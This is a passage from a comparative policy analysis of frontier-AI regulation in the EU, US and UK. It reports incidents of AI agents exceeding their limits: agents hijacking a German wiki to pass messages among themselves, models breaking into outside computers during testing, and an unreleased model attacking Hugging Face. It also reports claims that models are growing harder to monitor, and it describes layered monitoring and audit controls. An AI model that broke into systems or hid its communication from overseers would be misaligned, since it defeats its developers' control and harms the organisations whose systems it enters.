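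All this takes staff time, but it need not delay a release by much. The developer must finish its framework at least two weeks before launch and send the model report by launch day, or up to 15 days later if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. It does not have to wait for approval, whereas it would under the agency that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

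With two exceptions, the Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test each model for systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. Neither California nor Illinois requires this outside testing.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already understands well. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no reason to expect a new kind of danger. Developers therefore don't have to pay for a full evaluation of every small or cheap variant.

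A company might try to abuse this exception by releasing a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last. The Code makes this difficult by allowing comparison only with an older model that has been through the full risk assessment or was on sale before the Code came out. A company therefore cannot compare its third model with a second one that skipped the assessment. The safeguard is weaker for models from before July 2025, which qualify without a full assessment unless there is reason to think their risks unacceptable.

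The second exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators but finds none. The company must have started its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified outsiders may be as scarce in Europe as in Illinois, so this exception could apply often. A company might also get no applicants because it offers low fees or harsh confidentiality terms.

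The Code makes a similar concession on theft. Its security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one anybody can already download. Guarding such a model would cost money, and a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, however, this exemption will cover more closed models.

### The companies that refused to sign

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all signed the whole Code in 2025, although Google complained that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's progress in AI. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

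Elon Musk's xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophes, but not the chapters on documentation and copyright. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The cost of preventing catastrophes therefore does not explain xAI's refusal to sign the rest.

Meta's complaint is partly justified, because the Code requires things the Act does not mention, such as free access for outside researchers and six-monthly reports. But Meta may leave these out if it can show the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. Refusing to sign may even take more work, since the company has to design its own method of compliance and persuade officials that it works.

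### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause of the Act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

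The Commission had wanted the rules to start once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amended rules came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

The EU postponed duties for AI systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

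According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the deadline was postponed because the standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time. These delays had made compliance "heavier than expected", and keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly.

This is a reasonable argument about waste. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. Without one, a firm that sells CV-sorting software has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and may have to pay them again when the standard appears. But public authorities and standards bodies caused much of the delay, and job applicants, pupils and borrowers, whose losses are not counted in companies' compliance costs, now have to wait longer for protection.

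For some AI systems, the delay will be much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the new dates need to comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years under the old rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

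### The five billion euros and the objections

The Commission said that its proposals would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the wider digital package of November 2025, which also dealt with data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks. It does not isolate what companies save from the AI delay, so it cannot be meaningfully compared with the harm that unregulated recruitment or credit systems might do. Neither this figure nor the often-quoted 2021 estimate that compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk system applies to frontier models.

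Civil society groups objected before the Commission published its proposals. In an open letter, 127 organisations called the package the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. Much of their criticism was about data protection, but they also opposed weakening the AI Act.

One dispute was over registration. A company can exempt its system from the high-risk duties if it decides that the system, although used in a high-risk area, poses no significant risk. The original Act required companies to enter such systems in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement, which would have made it hard for outsiders to notice wrongful exemptions. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form, which saves companies less money than the Commission's proposal would have but still lets critics check the exemptions.

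Some of the other changes are permanent:

- The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding.
- Most of the Act's duties for AI in machinery will move into the separate law on machinery.
- Companies with fewer than 750 employees can now get some of the concessions meant for small firms, if their turnover is no more than €150 million or their balance sheet no more than €129 million.

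The amendments also ban, from December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, and general image generators whose developers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause on AI regulation. American laws on catastrophic risk do not cover this harm, while the EU regulated it more strictly in the same law that postponed protection against biased recruitment.

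### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The general-purpose duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model while officials were also trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson could say only that the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began in August 2026.

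Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models, test them and restrict their sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with less than an hour's revenue for a first violation in New York. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

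The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found officials very cooperative before August and thinks they now expect companies to have their documents ready.

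The Office is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, or roughly one for each company that received a request. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office. The July amendments gave the Office more work, including supervising AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Legislators told the Commission to provide enough staff for this, but left the funding to the normal budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies it finds in breach.

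### Incidents without a clear duty to report

OpenAI filed the first known incident report under the new powers. Outside researchers had discovered that the company's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly only in September.

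The European Union's rules leave a larger gap for unreleased models, because they exempt research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for July's attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model it had never released. The exemption makes sense for keeping costs down, since most experiments never become products, but an unreleased model can evidently do harm outside the laboratory. SB 53 is better designed here, because it requires large developers to manage the risks of using their models internally.

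Officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the July incidents before the news became public, Euronext reports. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

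In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups ask the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to develop ways to check companies' claims about computation and test results, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. A company that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ would escape those duties unless somebody noticed.

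### Which companies got relief

The EU has become less willing to impose costs on ordinary businesses, but it has not relaxed its main safety duties for frontier developers. The companies that wrote to it in 2025 asked for a pause on both sets of rules, but the EU delayed only those for high-risk systems. The 16-month delay applies to companies of any size, from a ten-person startup to a multinational bank that scores borrowers, and also covers a frontier developer that sells recruitment software.

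The EU may have treated frontier developers and makers of high-risk systems differently more because of what guidance was ready than because it had changed its mind about cost. Frontier developers had had a detailed Code since July 2025, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. Late standards could explain why the EU postponed the high-risk rules, but they cannot explain why it permanently softened the duty to train staff or extended concessions to medium-sized companies. Legislators justified those changes by citing the burden on business.

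Politics probably made the choice easier. The high-risk rules affect companies in every member state, including many companies that have never built an AI model, while the frontier rules affect a handful of developers, most of them American or Chinese, for whom a few more evaluators are a minor expense. The EU can be strict with these developers at little visible cost to European firms, though that would change if one of them kept a new model out of Europe.

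The EU rules currently in force cover only part of the EU's definition of safety. The rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control already apply, but many of those meant to prevent unfair decisions about jobs, schooling and loans will not apply until December 2027.

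## The United States federal government's turn from safety to security

In 2023 and 2024, the American federal government used the term "AI safety" to cover almost as many harms as the European Union's AI Act does. Under President Donald Trump, officials have focused on weapons, cyberattacks and competition with China, and have tried to stop states from passing AI laws they consider too expensive. They have still imposed large costs on developers when they saw a threat to national security. In June 2026, for example, they barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

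### The broad meaning of 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, in October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry.

The reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that state legislators later copied. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* explains that a developer had to notify the government before starting a large training run. It also had to report the results of its safety tests. Officials could not stop the training or block a release, so for a company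 that already tested its models, the main extra work was writing the reports.

Biden also told agencies to address discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and the effects of AI on workers, mostly using powers they already had. The next month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Safety Institute.

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members came from companies, universities, unions and civil society, then considered what the institute should work on. In its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), the committee called AI safety "expansive" and said it covered bias and discrimination as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It wanted the institute to study simple automated decision systems as well as frontier models, and to consider both near-term and distant risks.

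One of their examples shows why bias is hard to separate from physical safety. A driverless car may fail to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians, which is discrimination but can also kill somebody. An institute that studied accidents and ignored bias might not find the cause.

NAIAC admitted that the evidence was thin. Safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research, and 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI covered only what a system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society. Evidence for catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative". The committee asked for substantial public funding to fill these gaps but did not discuss how much developers should spend, and a broad definition of safety costs companies little when it carries no duties.

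### What changed when the institute became CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". He told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses and covert influence in foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

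Discrimination, damage to workers and most other social harms were no longer part of the job. It is less clear whether loss of control still was. Lutnick did not list it, but a month later the administration's AI Action Plan called for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

The institute's work changed less than its name. It had already set up a task force on national security risks under Biden, in November 2024, and it kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after it was renamed CAISI.

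The federal government seems to treat misleading political content as a security concern only when a foreign rival is responsible for it. In the Action Plan, officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Yet when CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. CAISI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which fits any definition of security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

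### The administration's case against costly rules

The main statement of policy is the United States federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. It argues that the country with the leading AI industry will set the world's standards and gain large economic and military advantages, and that AI is therefore "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". On this view, a rule that slows American developers also raises the chance that China overtakes them, a risk that companies' compliance budgets don't include.

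The argument is coherent but hard to use for setting a limit, because nobody has estimated how much a yearly audit, for instance, would raise China's chance of winning. If officials assume that the loss would be enormous, almost any rule seems too burdensome, just as almost any precaution seems worthwhile to someone who assumes that a catastrophe is likely. The same argument supports spending on security, since a stolen American model would help China catch up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, counts 55 uses of the word "security" in the plan.

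The administration also wanted to limit what states could impose. Federal law can override state law (preemption), but this normally takes an act of Congress. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The Action Plan instead proposed that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether those rules interfered with its work. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that went further, creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining limits on funding for states with "onerous" ones. Neither method cancels a law directly. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and the threat of losing funding works only on states that need the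 money.

Trump gave three main reasons in the December order. Fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for startups. Some laws against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Some states were also, in effect, regulating companies beyond their borders. In March 2026 the White House (2026) published recommendations for a national law. CSIS describes the aim as a light-touch framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

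The complaint about fifty sets of rules is fair for AI law in general, because states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects. It is weaker for frontier AI, where the three state laws are nearly identical and exempt startups from the heaviest duties. Overriding these laws would save a large developer some duplicate filings, but most of its compliance cost would remain unless Congress also dropped the duties themselves.

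CSIS thinks Congress should treat the states as test beds. The strictest bills failed and the moderate ones passed, so federal legislators already have a model that companies can accept. This is good evidence of which rules can pass but much weaker evidence of which rules prevent harm, since most of these laws are new or not yet in force.

### Mythos and the measures of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The model could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. CSIS reports that the White House then considered, for the first time under this administration, reviewing the most capable models before release.

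Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, this would be stricter than any American state law on frontier AI, because developers would have to prove safety before releasing a model, as drug companies do.

The order Trump issued in June lets companies give the government access to their models before release. CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements let officials learn about a dangerous capability before the public can use it, and they require little more than staff time. But companies may decline to take part, and the arrangements give the government no power to block a model that does badly in testing.

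On 12 June the federal government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

| Measure | Could officials keep a model from users? | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release, as Hassett described it | Yes, until the developer proved it safe | Delay, or the whole return on the model |
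| The order issued in June | No | Staff time and early access |
| CAISI's testing agreements | No | Staff time and early access |
| Export directive of 12 June | Yes, from anyone who was not an American citizen | Foreign sales of two models |

If a hypothetical developer earned $4 billion a year from foreign customers for two models, losing those customers would cost it about $330 million a month, or 330 times the maximum fine for a first violation under New York's law. A British hospital that wanted to use Mythos to find holes in its own software would also be unable to do so. A test based on citizenship also excludes foreign researchers who live in America but allows access to American criminals.

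CSIS concludes that the administration firmly opposes regulation, but that this opposition reaches its limits when a model becomes more capable than voluntary arrangements were designed for. Events fit that conclusion, though the law may also explain part of the contrast. Presidents already have wide powers over exports, whereas a compulsory review of every frontier model would probably have needed a new act of Congress or a bold reading of an old one. Officials may have chosen the more expensive measure partly because they could impose it at once.

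### The White House Accord

Over the following months, developers disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during testing. Anthropic reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

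1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
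4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

If the monitoring software fails to detect an agent leaving its test environment, the internal team should discover the gap. If the team misses it, the auditor may find it, and the board committee can then insist on a repair that managers would rather postpone until after a launch.

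Some accounts call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball uses that name in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* for a pact with the same date, signatories and four points, so the two appear to be the same agreement.

The Accord mostly covers the harms CAISI tests for, plus models that act against their developers' intentions. Its auditor has a harder job than the one in Illinois, who mainly checks compliance. But Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit, while the Accord has no penalties.

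Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also gave a practical reason for leaving the work to them, saying that frontier models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to examine them. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who misused the models. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Trump was only speaking to reporters, but the remark fits a policy that treats AI harm mainly as the work of criminals and foreign enemies.

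The commitments had no firm dates at first. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is listed in its place. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have standards to measure the controls against, although a month matters little if the standards turn out to be good.

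### Too weak or too intrusive

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks voluntary promises cannot work. Pascal told NPR that reducing the harm would take "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. Before the signing, Wheeler had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI laboratories need a reason to make decisions in the public interest.

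Their case got some support on the day of the ceremony. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the Accord describes might have raised the same warnings and been dismissed too. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but its members also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a launch is delayed.

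A shared agreement could in principle ease the competitive pressure to release early. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the reports on whether a company's controls work go to its own board, so rivals may be unable to tell who is breaking the agreement.

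The signatories disagree about how much more they should accept. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord is compatible with both views, because its signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

That possibility worries people who want less government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the pact "in many ways a positive step" because it relies on self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. One danger from a libertarian point of view is the cost if Congress required outside auditors and board committees without exempting small laboratories.

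Another problem is pressure, because a company that needs export licences or federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a president's request. Congress does not vote on a voluntary agreement, and courts do not review it. The June directive is a stronger example, since it could remove a company's foreign market without any new law.

### Congress and the new name for AI

Congress could settle both complaints by deciding which duties are compulsory and what limits apply to the president, but Duball reports an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

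Trump opposes federal safety legislation, although the White House asked Congress for an AI law in March. The two positions are compatible if he wants a law that restrains the states but objects to one that adds duties for developers. Many members of Congress who would accept restraints on the states want duties for developers in return, which may be why Congress has passed neither.

On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out, and agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

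When the government replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in the institute's name, it also narrowed the institute's job. Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", has so far changed no duties or budgets, but it could cause confusion. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and the possible loss of control over such a system is a large part of the debate about safety. A rule for "Super Intelligence" might now also cover ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump defended the term that week but conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

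### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The NSA reportedly wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Cryptography protects bank payments, medical records and military messages. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

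Publishing a cryptographic weakness calls for caution because people can exploit it much faster than they can repair it. A software company may fix an ordinary bug in days, but replacing a widely used encryption method takes years because banks, phones and government systems all have to change. Publishing too early could therefore expose a great deal of old data. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications but can use a weakness that nobody else knows about to break into foreign ones.

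OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. These steps will probably burden the companies less than stopping the research would, though some honest cryptographers may find the models less useful.

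In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If that is right, a pause by two American companies would give everyone else time to find the same weaknesses and delay the people who have to replace the encryption.

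## The United Kingdom's security institute and unwritten AI law

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, some of them before release, but no British law obliges developers to allow this, so the institute depends on their cooperation. Labour came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not published a bill by early December 2026.

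### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. According to The Independent, Sunak wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". That fitted the government's definition of AI safety, which covered preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). In practice the policy may have been narrower. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that a House of Lords committee complained in 2024 that ministers had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". The committee wanted more attention to near-term security and societal risks, and to economic opportunities.

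Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Computer Weekly, the government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the change would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) compared this message with Washington's.

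"Security" in this sense is broader than what the American states call catastrophe. The British institute's remit includes a criminal using a model to empty one pensioner's bank account, a harm far below California's threshold.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's list, unless the institute had never done much about bias. But the institute clearly kept working on loss of control. In November 2026 it warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human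 control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's research therefore covers more than its name suggests, because a model that escapes control without anyone attacking it is a safety problem under the definition Lin and colleagues proposed.

### Whether the narrower remit makes sense

The institute has good reasons to specialise. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the institute has to compete with AI companies to hire them. Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. A government body that judged whether a model's political answers were misleading would also be judging lawful speech, and developers might then hesitate to give it access to their unreleased models.

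Critics object that the other regulators may not do the work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worry that the government is "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) later found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates the others. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee of MPs and peers called for an AI law and complained that developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

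That last complaint weakens the argument for leaving bias to other regulators. A prison service or an employer can check one product, often without seeing the underlying model. An institute with early access could test the model once, before thousands of organisations built on it. Someone with similar access would have to run any discrimination tests the institute did not.

Kyle's decision saved developers very little, because the institute cannot make them fix the problems it finds. The decision mainly changed how the government spends taxpayers' money and which evidence it collects.

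### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July repeated the intention. Such a law would have been far narrower than the EU's AI Act. In February 2025, the month Kyle renamed the institute, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to keep in line with the Trump administration.

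The other reason was economic growth. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan responded by describing a package of reforms and investments to use AI "to power national renewal" (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). In a Lords debate the following June, one speaker said that the government feared impeding growth and cited Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's consultation on AI regulation had still not opened, and the speaker asked when it would.

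Ministers answered such questions by pointing to existing rules that apply where someone uses AI. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, one minister also cited new powers over illegal chatbot content and some voluntary requirements. Such rules do little to stop someone building a weapon with a model's help, since that person is already breaking the law.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that this was not the right approach. Burnham had also abolished the technology department, and ministers admitted that parts of it had no other department to move to, according to Koopman (2026), in *Government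 admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The reorganisation probably made it harder to draft an AI bill.

Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded less open to legislation at Labour's party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

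John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Breese also describes a lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images against the developer Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would not affect a model trained in California or China and then used in London.

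### Ten gaps in British law

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is the most detailed British argument for legislation. The committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, published it on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and legislators elsewhere have dealt with most of them at least in part:

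| What Britain lacks | A comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | California defines a catastrophe, but developers choose their own thresholds |
| A legal right of access to models | EU, since August 2026 |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | California, in part, through safety frameworks |
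| Safety evidence before release | The EU's Code of Practice, although developers can sometimes send the model report just after launch |
| Compulsory incident reports | California, New York and the EU |
| A power to restrict or halt deployment | The EU can restrict a model's sale |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | SB 1047 would have covered altered copies of open-weight models, but Newsom vetoed it |
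| Liability and redress | EU product liability rules that cover software from December 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California |

On the first gap, the committee said that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers, companies and universities. Ministers followed much the same procedure for the industrial sites at Canvey Island, and Khlaaf and West want something similar for AI.

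Setting the limit would be harder than deciding who sets it. No developer could show that its model met a yearly risk limit like HSE's, so ministers would probably have to limit what a model can do, such as how much it helps a novice in a laboratory trial. They would then have to judge how much danger a given capability creates, which developers now do in their safety frameworks.

The power to restrict or halt deployment would matter most when the institute and a company disagree. At present the company can deploy its model even if the institute objects. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A halt could cost a developer all its British sales of a model. Officials could halt a closed model after release and lift the order later, but they would have to act on an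 open-weight model before anyone downloaded it.

The committee also suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This would go further than California's law, under which a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but has no general duty to make its models safe. How much further would depend on the wording, since an absolute duty would require every possible precaution, while one modelled on ALARP would take cost into account. The committee thinks Britain may need to combine this duty with targeted regulation of known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A framework of rights could cover some of the harms that the institute no longer studies.

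The committee presented safety rules as a way to get more from AI, arguing that people will not adopt technology they do not trust. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The top of that range would mean up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, while the bottom would mean about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

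These figures measure what AI might contribute, not how much of that a safety law would put at risk. If a law delayed the whole contribution by three months, annual output would be up to £9.5 billion lower than without the law. If it delayed one model in 25, and customers could use a rival's in the meantime, the loss would be far smaller. The committee's argument about trust has a similar weakness, since the OECD's range does not show how much of the gain depends on people trusting AI. The committee also hopes that Britain can sell its expertise in testing AI to other countries, which would turn some compliance costs into British income.

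### Burnham's line in the sand

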